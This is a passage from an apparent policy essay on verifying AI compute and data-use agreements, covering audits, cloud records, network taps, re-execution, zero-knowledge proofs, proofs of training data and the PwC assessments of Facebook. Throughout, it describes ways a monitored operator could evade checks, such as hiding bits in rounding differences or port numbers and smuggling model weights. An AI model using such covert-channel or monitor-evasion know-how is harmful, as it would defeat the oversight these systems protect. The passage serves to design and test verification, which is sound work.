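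Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. Someone would still have to recognise it from the description, and the sample would not reveal research that the company had classed as customer service.

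A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. An auditor chosen by the company could face the same pressures as the auditors in Gujarat. Dean and Larsen also want penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies already publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves, for fear of signing something false.

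### How much an error of 6 per cent matters

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown. A company would have much more to gain from false records if accurate ones forced it to cut its research while competitors watched. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under this pressure.

That figure is their estimate of how well a stronger audit would work, not an error rate measured in completed audits. It depends on their assumptions about which safeguards companies would adopt and how reliable those would be. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Better evidence would come from a trial in which one team tried to mislead the auditors and another knew the true allocation.

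If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total compute, that is accurate enough for some rules but not others. A company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 21 per cent, which would break a 15 per cent cap but still be a large cut from 66 per cent. It is not accurate enough for a limit on the size of a single training run. Six per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100s. With Larkfield's chip speed and utilisation, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about thirty times Larkfield's limit.

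Other ways of slowing AI development would have the same problem. Some people would rather make companies wait before using a new model for their own work. Lifland points out that an auditor would then have to make sure no internal job was running the restricted model, which again requires an account of all the company's compute.

### Records that the company did not write

An auditor can test a company's log against chip purchases, electricity readings, cloud invoices and interviews.

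Inspectors can learn from sellers' records how many chips the company bought, and can visit to count how many are still there. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had physical access. They expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Data centres can also be in unlikely places. SF Compute, which finds and rents out computing power, investigated a promising site in rural America and discovered AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop, according to Hindustan Times. Companies' announcements are a poor substitute for delivery records, because many announced data centres end up much smaller than planned or never open.

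An electricity meter can help the auditor check whether chips declared idle really were. Suppose each of Larkfield's chips, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle. Larkfield's declaration implies that the cluster used about 24.0 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. If the supposedly idle chips had been working, it would have used 25.9, or 8 per cent more. A good meter can measure that difference, but the auditor would also need to know how much power the declared jobs should have used, since some jobs make chips work harder than others. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify jobs from power readings if the company were trying to mislead the auditor. Temporary access to the code would help, because the auditor could then measure the power use of jobs whose purpose was known.

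A cloud invoice shows how many chips an AI company paid to rent and for how long, but not what the company used them for. The auditor should get a copy of the invoice directly from the cloud provider and compare it with the company's bank payments. A payment to an unfamiliar provider would be a reason to ask about undeclared compute.

Interviews can reveal what a job was for. For example, an engineer might be able to explain why a job labelled as customer service ran for six weeks without serving any customers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Both methods are simple and could start without new technology.

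Competition for chips inside AI companies may make interviews more useful. Hindustan Times reports that Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher at Google, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Musk reportedly made some of his engineers explain every week how they were using chips. People who compete for compute are likely to notice where it goes, and they write their messages about it without an auditor in mind. But an auditor can benefit from this only if it can choose whom to interview, and OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators restrict that choice.

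### The cloud provider as a witness

A cloud provider knows who its customers are, how many chips each one rents and when. It may also be able to measure how busy the chips are and how much data passes between them. An auditor could use these records to confirm a customer's reported compute totals without exposing the customer's models or conversations. The records would be especially useful for checking that a customer's declaration is complete, because a rented cluster that the customer left out would still appear in its provider's records.

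Providers might also notice patterns that suggest a customer is dividing or altering its jobs to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this, based on assumptions about providers' capabilities that they consider realistic. But each provider sees only its own machines, so an auditor would need to combine records from all of a customer's providers.

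American export controls already rely on data centres to know their customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says that, under the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, the government treats a data centre abroad as potentially in violation if it does not answer questions about its customers. This removes an advantage of staying silent, but the government still has to check whether the answers are true. The rule does not currently cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

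Providers can have strong reasons to protect a customer. TechRadar, citing The New York Times, reports that SpaceX leases computing power to Anthropic for $3.1 billion a month and to Google for $800 million a month. These leases bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The agreements could last until 2029, but either customer can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could lose about $37 billion a year in revenue if it reported a violation by Anthropic. In the condition q × L > b, b would therefore be very large, even after subtracting the cost of running the chips and allowing for the chance of renting them to someone else.

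SpaceX also develops its own AI models and competes with Anthropic, so it might gain from an accusation against Anthropic. An auditor should be wary of SpaceX's testimony, whether it supports or contradicts Anthropic's account, and ask for records that SpaceX made routinely before any dispute began.

Shareholdings create a more lasting tie. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, and all three rent computing power to the company they invested in. A finding that forced the customer to stop training could both cost the provider rental income and lower the value of its stake in the customer. Smaller companies can be in the same position. According to Hindustan Times, one infrastructure partner promised the start-up Arcee both capital and computing power, but the deal collapsed when the data centre was delayed.

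A provider's records still have some value despite these conflicts of interest. An invoice is hard to falsify without also falsifying the accounts, and a provider that wanted to keep its customer would be more likely to stay silent than to invent figures. Legally requiring providers to send monthly usage totals to a regulator would help, because a provider that left out a cluster would then be filing a false report. The provider could also tell the customer that the law required the disclosure.

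When a company uses its own data centres, no outside cloud provider can confirm its compute records. Google is its own cloud provider for much of its work, so an auditor would have to rely on chip suppliers, electricity companies and employees. Chip purchases are also less useful as evidence in Google's case, because it designs many of its own AI chips.

### What the law requires companies to report

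The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The total is cumulative for each model, unlike Larkfield's limit, which resets every 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also record the amount of training compute in its technical documentation and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request.

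Scher and Thiergart note that the size of a training run is only sometimes a good proxy for risk, and they expect that rules may eventually need to cover other uses of compute. But lawmakers can write a compute threshold into law more easily than a description of a dangerous model, and a developer can usually predict how much compute a training run will use before it begins.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define the models it covers. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids certain false statements, but does not require them to publish how much compute they used.

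Authorities therefore rely on developers' own figures, at least to begin with. Under the EU's law, the developer estimates its training compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and notifies the Commission. The Commission can demand more information, examine a model and fine a company that supplies false information. The EU's panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that seems to have crossed the threshold. These powers are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. The routine reports cover individual models, not all of a developer's chips, so the Commission could confirm every operation in a declared training run without learning about another run the company had carried out.

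## Recording workloads when neither side trusts the other's hardware

An auditor who compares Larkfield's log with invoices and chip deliveries relies on records that other people made for other purposes. A monitor could instead record the data that enter and leave the data centre itself. Between rival states, this would normally be unworkable because the owner would not let a rival's device read its traffic, and the rival would not trust a recording from the owner's device. Cankaya designs for an extreme version of this problem, in which each side is a government that colludes with all its companies and has some of the world's best hackers.

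His solution starts with a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data-centre link. He and four colleagues describe the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and his own working paper covers the rest of the system. The system would let a monitor test what a cluster had computed without seeing the data, and neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

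### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose Larkfield's country and a rival agree to run only the AI models on an approved list. A customer then asks Larkfield's chatbot to summarise a contract.

The request enters the data centre through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. The monitor's tap on that fibre groups the passing packets and hashes each group. It does not separate requests, so a single hash may cover the end of the contract summary and the start of another user's recipe.

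The tap sends only the hashes to the monitor. Larkfield receives an identical copy, and both sides record when each hash arrives. The tap adds no timestamps, because it could hide a message in their last few digits. Larkfield stores the traffic itself and keeps an index of which hashes belong to which job. The hashes serve as commitments, so Larkfield can no longer change the traffic unnoticed.

A hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. A typical AI model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the monitor could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to look up Larkfield's answers. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, because there are far too many combinations to try.

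Weeks later, the monitor picks some hashes at random, and one of them covers the contract summary. The monitor sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. Larkfield must supply the traffic behind that hash, the matching part of its index and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation. At least three computers receive this material, including one that Larkfield's side trusts, one that the monitor trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hash, reruns the declared model on the customer's request, compares the new answer with the recorded one, and then checks that the model is on the approved list.

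The computers release nothing until their results agree, and the monitor never reads the contract. If the computers find no problem, the result might be just the list of hashes the monitor asked about. If they find a forbidden model, the result could identify the hashes concerned.

Re-running a modern model takes powerful AI chips, which neither side may be able to build for itself. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side a small, simple computer that it trusts, which passes the heavy work to a fast machine that nobody trusts. The small computer sends the customer's request but withholds Larkfield's recorded answer, which a sabotaged machine could otherwise repeat. The fast machine can then produce a match only by doing the calculation.

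Deciding whether a conversation amounts to fraud or propaganda is much harder than checking a list of models. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, which would have to withstand text designed to manipulate them. The monitor can also use better software to inspect the traffic behind old hashes for as long as Larkfield has to keep it, so a cheat would have to fool software that does not yet exist.

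### Checking a device by splitting its light

Larkfield has good reason to fear that the monitor's tap could send out stolen data among the hashes. An *optical splitter* removes much of this risk. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues into both. It contains no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives Larkfield a copy of everything the tap sends. Larkfield calculates the same hashes from its own stored traffic and compares them with that copy, so it would detect even a single extra bit sent by the tap.

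The tap could still signal by varying the timing of the hashes, or by altering the light in a way that an ordinary receiver ignores. Larkfield therefore puts a relay on the fibre that converts the light into electrical pulses and sends out new light on its own schedule. Larkfield's relay could alter the hashes, so a second splitter after the relay returns a copy of its output to the monitor's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

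Larkfield could also hide messages in the customer traffic. Every connection has a port number, and choosing 5000 instead of 5001 would convey one bit to an accomplice outside. The tap works alongside an *active warden*, a device that overwrites such fields with random numbers. Either side could hide messages in these numbers if it chose them alone, so each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the warden combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

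Each side still needs some chips of its own that it trusts, but the only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical components and enclosures, which are far easier to inspect than a modern chip.

### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the monitor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a fraction p of the records is false, each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true record, and the chance that k checks all miss the false ones is (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a cluster that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 96 per cent. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for ten billion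 records as for ten million.

The formula assumes that Larkfield committed to its records before the monitor chose which ones to check, and that it could not predict the choice. It also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposed only one false record in ten, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 96 per cent to 27 per cent.

Random checks are likely to miss rare violations. A single forbidden conversation among a billion records would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being sampled. Random checks are therefore better suited to rules about large-scale conduct than to rules that one conversation could break.

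The p in the formula is also a share of records, not of compute. A secret training run could occupy an eighth of Larkfield's cluster for months while sending almost nothing through the tap. The tap would make it harder to get the finished model out of the building, but it would not directly reveal the training. The monitor also needs compute accounting to rule out such a run.

Sampling also cannot detect work done on a machine whose traffic nobody recorded, such as one in a second building without a tap. Checking more records would not help, because that work is not in them.

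### Other ways to catch the same violation

Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six layers of verification. The other two technical layers are security features inside the chips, and analogue sensors (such as power meters) used with re-execution. The remaining three are whistleblowing programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

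Security features inside a chip could give the most detailed view of its work, with the smallest margin of error. But the monitor would have to trust the chip's supplier, and companies might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Taps and sensors suit existing data centres better because inspectors can add some versions of them to chips already in use. Sensors reveal less about each job than taps do.

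The layers that rely on people are the least precise, but they can provide evidence of activity outside the monitored building. An electrician who wired Larkfield's second site could reveal it, even though a tap at the first site could not detect it. Intelligence agencies might find the second site without Larkfield's cooperation, but they might be unable to share their evidence.

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it 22 per cent of the time. Taps and power sensors in the same building are less independent than that, because a corrupt guard might let someone tamper with both.

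### Proving a computation without revealing it

A serious drawback of the sealed computers for Larkfield is that its private data have to enter a machine that the monitor trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. Larkfield's own computers would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the monitor could check it without seeing the model's weights.

Researchers have built systems that do this for single answers. One, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the monitor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rule. The 100 chips would add a negligible amount to the cost of a 200,000-chip fleet. He expects each proof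 to take about ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger, but nobody has tested this.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes many more operations and each step depends on the one before. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different method could reduce this to between 2 and 10 per cent of the training cost.

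Before training, the company would publish a hash that commits it to the model's design, its starting weights and its training data. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, while taps independently hashed the data passing between servers. An auditor could then pick any step and ask about randomly chosen numbers in it. The company would repeat that step and prove that the chosen numbers were computed correctly from the committed ones, without revealing the model or the data.

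Most of the saving comes from checking a random sample of the result instead of the whole calculation. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a result were wrong, 4,605 random checks would miss every error about once in 10^20 attempts.

The proofs could also enforce a compute cap. Each one would include a running total of operations, and the company could not produce a valid proof once the total passed its declared limit. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could use such a total to check a developer's own estimate.

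Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an extra cost of $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable. A realistic mixture of small and large challenges would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000, so the auditor would request few such proofs.

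Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full model, even one with a million parameters, in the number format that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say that failure could force them to redesign the method. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Their first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These techniques are increasingly important in the most advanced systems.

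Verifiers would still need the taps even with zero-knowledge proofs. Without an independent record of the data moving between servers, a company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. A proof about a genuine run would also reveal nothing about a second run elsewhere.

### What exists and what is still on paper

| Part of the system | Stage | Reported speed, scale or cost |
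|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden messages from traffic | Built, using a reprogrammed network switch | Links of 100 gigabits per second |
| The new tap's handling of traffic | Simulated in software | About 39 megabits per second |
| Storing a year of traffic | Estimated for 100,000 chips | €22.5 million at most |
| Sealed computers for re-execution | Design | Perhaps three server racks, with no reported cost |
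| Exact re-execution by imitating the original chip | Prototype | A model with 4 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one answer | Built | 13 billion parameters, 803 seconds on one chip |
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured on eight chips | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training run | Design | 2 to 10 per cent of the training cost, by estimate |

Cankaya and colleagues wrote the simulation in Python, a slow programming language, and it ran about 8,000 times too slowly for the 40 gigabytes per second they expect from a cluster of 100,000 chips. But they calculate that twelve hashing circuits, taking up about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable chip, could handle about 51 gigabytes per second.

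Network taps are already common in other industries. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. This is good evidence that taps can keep up with heavy traffic. However, the exchange does not have to protect its taps from a foreign government that owns the building they are in.

Many people are now working on the missing parts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss re-execution, zero-knowledge proofs, analogue sensors and related methods. But the parts in the table come from separate projects, and testing each one successfully would not show that they work together under attack.

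### After a mismatch

A check can fail in several ways. If Larkfield cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces traffic that does not match it, Larkfield fails the challenge outright. A broken disk is no excuse, because Larkfield can keep backups. If the traffic matches but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, Larkfield may have lied about the job, or a technical fault may have occurred. If the sealed computers disagree with each other, one of them may be faulty or sabotaged, so no result is released and the disagreement has to be investigated.

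Technical faults will be common at this scale. Chips sometimes produce a wrong result without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A training run of ten million chip-hours would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 of these errors even if nobody cheated.

Suppose accidental faults cause a mismatch in one check in 10,000, and the monitor makes 3,200 checks a day at each of 100 data centres. One of the 100 falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records. Each day, this data centre has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one mismatch, but about 27 of the 99 honest data centres will produce one too. If the monitor knows only that a data centre had a mismatch that day, the chance that it is the cheat is about 3 per cent.

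Counting mismatches over a longer period works much better. In ten days an honest operator would average about three, and the cheat about 35. A more patient cheat that falsified only 0.01 per cent of its records would average about six, which might look like chance. Over a year, it would average about 234, compared with about 117 for an honest operator. That difference is too large to be chance, but the monitor could recognise it only if it knew how many mismatches an honest data centre produces. Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing to find the typical causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system.

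Uncertainty about the cause also weakens deterrence. Cankaya borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary wants to cheat without anyone noticing, and has no reason to try when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

This is the auditor's condition, q × L > b, applied to the operator. If cheating would gain Larkfield $1 billion and the chance of detection is 96 per cent, a penalty of $1.05 billion is enough to deter it. But if Larkfield could pass off nine out of ten detected violations as malfunctions, the penalty would have to exceed $10.4 billion. There may be no realistic penalty large enough to deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage.

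Treating every mismatch as cheating would also fail, because false accusations would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on an investigation that reveals more information at each stage and ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice. It might begin by repeating the calculation and checking neighbouring records, then move to the server's repair history, and end with engineers from both sides examining the server. He leaves the details open because they are partly political. The two sides would also have to decide who gives the verdict. If the accused government could veto it, as Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea, even a conclusive investigation might have no consequences.

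The agreement also has to set a maximum failure rate for the monitor's own equipment and require an investigation of any device that exceeds it. A malicious device in the sealed environment could send its owner one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, though an occasional failure would reveal very little.

### Can anyone guard the building?

The system depends on the recorded fibres being the only way to get information in or out. Servers can also signal by radio, sound or fluctuations on a power line, and a technician can carry a disk out. Cankaya would have inspectors watch the perimeter, control who enters, and install sensors, signal jammers and power-line filters. He thinks keeping hidden traffic below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating it, and does not claim that these measures would stop every hidden signal.

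That would stop some violations. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a 500-word message would take less than half a minute, so Larkfield could still secretly use a forbidden model to answer a short, valuable question. The sealed computers need stricter protection because they handle model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter, but they are easier to guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or power them.

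### Repeating a calculation exactly

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, because it would round down after each addition. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round it to 101. Modern chips divide their work in ways that can change the order, and a tiny difference in the result can change which word a model outputs.

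If a monitor tolerates such differences, Larkfield can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that Larkfield could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining in the recorded traffic.

They reply that exact repetition is possible if the operator logs the type of chip, the exact weights and software, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya says that only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and that recording it takes a single number. His prototype shows that software can reproduce the original chip's rounding, but he did not design it for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software for running large models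 repeatably, reportedly with little loss of performance.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding targets for slowing training by verifying inference. A system would have to account for more than 95 per cent of computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or reduce the capacity for hidden data below 0.01 per cent. The essay mentions no prototype that meets any of these targets. Frequent wiping looks especially difficult. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of one group of servers with random data would take tens of minutes.

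### What it would cost

Cankaya believes that governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These percentages are targets rather than estimates of what the system would cost. The €22.5 million for storage is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with 100,000 chips, even though it assumes very wasteful storage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost little more than the salaries of a small team of engineers for a few months.

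The larger expenses are harder to predict, and nobody has published a budget for the guards, enclosures and power filters that hundreds of buildings would need. Training would probably cost more to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data during training, so a monitor would need either a guarded area large enough for the whole run or much faster taps inside it. One participant in a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready.

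### Sites outside the system

The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover hidden data centres. The monitor would have to find those through chip sales records, intelligence or informants.

Baker and colleagues exclude small sites so that verification does not intrude on small-scale uses of AI. This is reasonable if small clusters cannot do much harm, but the right cut-off depends on the rule being verified. Several clusters below the cut-off could also carry out a large training run together.

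## Checking how data are used when the data holder runs the system

Compute accounting works because a chip-hour that Larkfield uses for one job is not available for another. But training on data does not use them up, so if Larkfield trained a model on its customers' conversations, an auditor would find none of them missing.

The extra training would barely show in the compute total either. A million conversations of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens. Adding them to a training run on ten trillion tokens would increase its compute by 0.01 per cent, while even the strengthened audit that Dean and Larsen propose could be wrong by about 6 per cent. The text would take up roughly four gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

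### Four claims about data

A company that promises to treat data properly may be making separate claims about where the data are, who had access to them, what the company used them for, and whether it has deleted them.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | The host's storage records and invoices, or a visit to the servers | Another copy exists somewhere else |
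| Who had access | Login records that someone other than the data holder keeps | An authorised person copied the data, or the records miss a way in |
| What the company used them for | Job logs, a training record that a monitor can partly repeat, tests of the finished model | The data went into a job that the company did not declare |
| Whether it deleted them | Deletion logs, destroyed encryption keys, searches of known backups | A copy of the data or of the key survived |

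A forgotten copy of the data can undermine all four claims, not just the claim of deletion. An inspector who finds Larkfield's conversations on a server in Dublin cannot tell whether there are copies elsewhere.

Tests of a finished model can also miss a violation. A suspicious customer could put an invented phrase into conversations with Larkfield's chatbot and later check whether a new model completes it. If it did, that would be strong evidence that Larkfield had trained the model on those conversations. A negative result would tell the customer little, because models do not reliably memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

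Encryption can make deletion easier to check. If Larkfield encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The monitor then has to account for copies of one short key instead of copies of a large archive. This doesn't help if someone kept a copy of the key or saved the data unencrypted while working with them.

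A promise to delete can also cover less than users expect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, made such a promise binding on Facebook in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The order gives the company up to 120 days to remove from its servers any information that a user has deleted, or to strip out whatever links that information to the user. It exempts backups for disaster recovery, data that Facebook needs for security, and anything that its existing systems make technically infeasible to delete. An auditor could therefore find deleted information still on Facebook's servers even though the company was complying.

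### Proofs of training data

The most developed technical method, the *proof of training data*, checks what a company used its data for. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* as a procedure by which a company convinces a monitor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The procedure should almost always pass an honest company and fail one that declares a false dataset.

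Their version works as follows.

1. Before training, the company hashes every item in its dataset. It joins the hashes together, adds a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to produce a *seed*.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data.
3. During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*.
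4. Afterwards, the company gives the monitor a training record containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The monitor recalculates the seed, runs quick tests on every stretch of training between two checkpoints, and repeats a few of those stretches.

The seed stops Larkfield from making up a more acceptable dataset after training. If the company trained on customer conversations and then removed them from the declared data, the remaining hashes would produce a different seed and a completely different order, which the checkpoints would not match. Larkfield also can't design data to push the model towards weights chosen in advance, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given item.

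The quick tests rely on a habit of AI models. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts something, so

memorisation of an item = average loss on unseen items − loss on that item.

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on one declared item is 3.0, the model's memorisation of that item is the difference, 0.2. Average memorisation of a stretch of the declared data should peak at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch. If it doesn't, the company may have made up the checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that running these tests on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training, not counting any stretches of training that the monitor repeats.

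They tried to defeat their own tests, mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one attack, they joined the records of two training runs. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. In another, they disguised the join with artificial checkpoints, but these lacked the usual pattern of memorisation. They could also detect when a company claimed to have trained on more data than it had used.

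Secretly adding data is harder to detect, because the monitor cannot test whether the model has memorised text that the monitor doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues detected this attack by repeating the training. They mixed 5 per cent computer code into one stretch of ordinary web text. The weights changed by an unusually large amount during that stretch, and re-running it with only the declared data produced noticeably different weights.

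If Larkfield broke its promise not to train on conversations, it would be adding data secretly. Suppose the training record has 18 stretches, as in the GPT-2 experiments, and Larkfield adds the conversations to only one. A monitor who repeated three stretches at random would have a one in six chance of choosing it. Larkfield could also hide the usual warning sign by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. If it spread a tiny addition across the whole run, every stretch would contain some, but the effect might be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect small additions, and so cannot yet reveal copyright violations. The method provides better evidence that a model learned mostly from the declared data than that it learned from nothing else.

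The method also requires the monitor to see the company's data, weights and code, and to have similar hardware to repeat the training. It does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the company does not know the data in advance. Like a zero-knowledge proof of training, it reveals nothing about other training runs.

Later work has dealt with some of these problems. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed that if a company records how its chips rounded certain results, a monitor using a different type of Nvidia chip can repeat the training exactly. The monitor no longer has to tolerate small differences, although the researchers too tested only small models. The zero-knowledge method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would keep the data private, but it is still a design. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, recognising code and data designed to pass a partial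 re-run.

In practice, companies and governments have relied on much simpler evidence. The cases of Facebook, TikTok and Microsoft show what monitors could learn from it.

### How PwC's assessments missed Cambridge Analytica

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required a privacy programme and an independent assessment of it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

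Apps that outside developers built on Facebook's platform could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. A researcher used a personality quiz to gather data on tens of millions of people and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) alleged that Facebook knew about the sale by December 2015. The public learned of the affair in March 2018.

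PwC's third assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, which includes the month by which Facebook allegedly knew about Cambridge Analytica. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". According to MIT Technology Review, it is not known whether anyone had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme were poorly designed to discover where data went. In its second report, PwC (2015) says it examined "Management's Assertion" that the programme was working, using criteria specific to the company. Facebook's management therefore supplied both the claim and the description of the system against which PwC tested that claim. PwC (2017) describes its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection, which can show that a company follows its procedures but cannot trace its data.

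The US Justice Department (2019) later alleged that the procedures themselves were weak. It said that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to data. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check that the policy followed its rules. Instead, the company relied on punishing developers who broke the rules, and allegedly treated them more leniently if they were valuable to its business. The department also alleged that Facebook did not tell its assessor this. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

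PwC might have learned more from Facebook's records of data requests. In September 2013 Facebook audited a set of apps and, according to the Justice Department, found that one had made more than 450 million requests in 30 days, about 33 per monthly user. An assessor who sampled such records could have asked why the app needed so much data.

Even those records would not have revealed the sale to Cambridge Analytica, because it took place after the data had left Facebook's servers. According to the complaint, when Facebook began investigating misuse by developers in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone or how others had used them. A truthful assessor would have had to report that nobody could verify what developers did with the data.

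PwC gave one early warning in its first assessment of Facebook, from 2013. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, the assessment said that a "lack of comprehensive monitoring" made it harder to detect wrongly applied privacy settings in other companies' software. PwC still gave Facebook a favourable overall verdict.

The FTC also received some of PwC's explanations through Facebook, the company PwC was assessing. In 2015 the FTC asked how PwC had examined the businesses that Facebook bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC with a letter of its own. In that letter, Facebook (2015) says that nine assertions and 61 controls defined its privacy programme. PwC wrote that it had read the letter and that the contents matched its own understanding. It also disclosed that it had left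 out acquired companies that still operated independently, and offered to speak to the FTC directly. Because these answers went through Facebook, it could see them all before the FTC did, although none of this shows that it altered PwC's findings.

### What the new order changed

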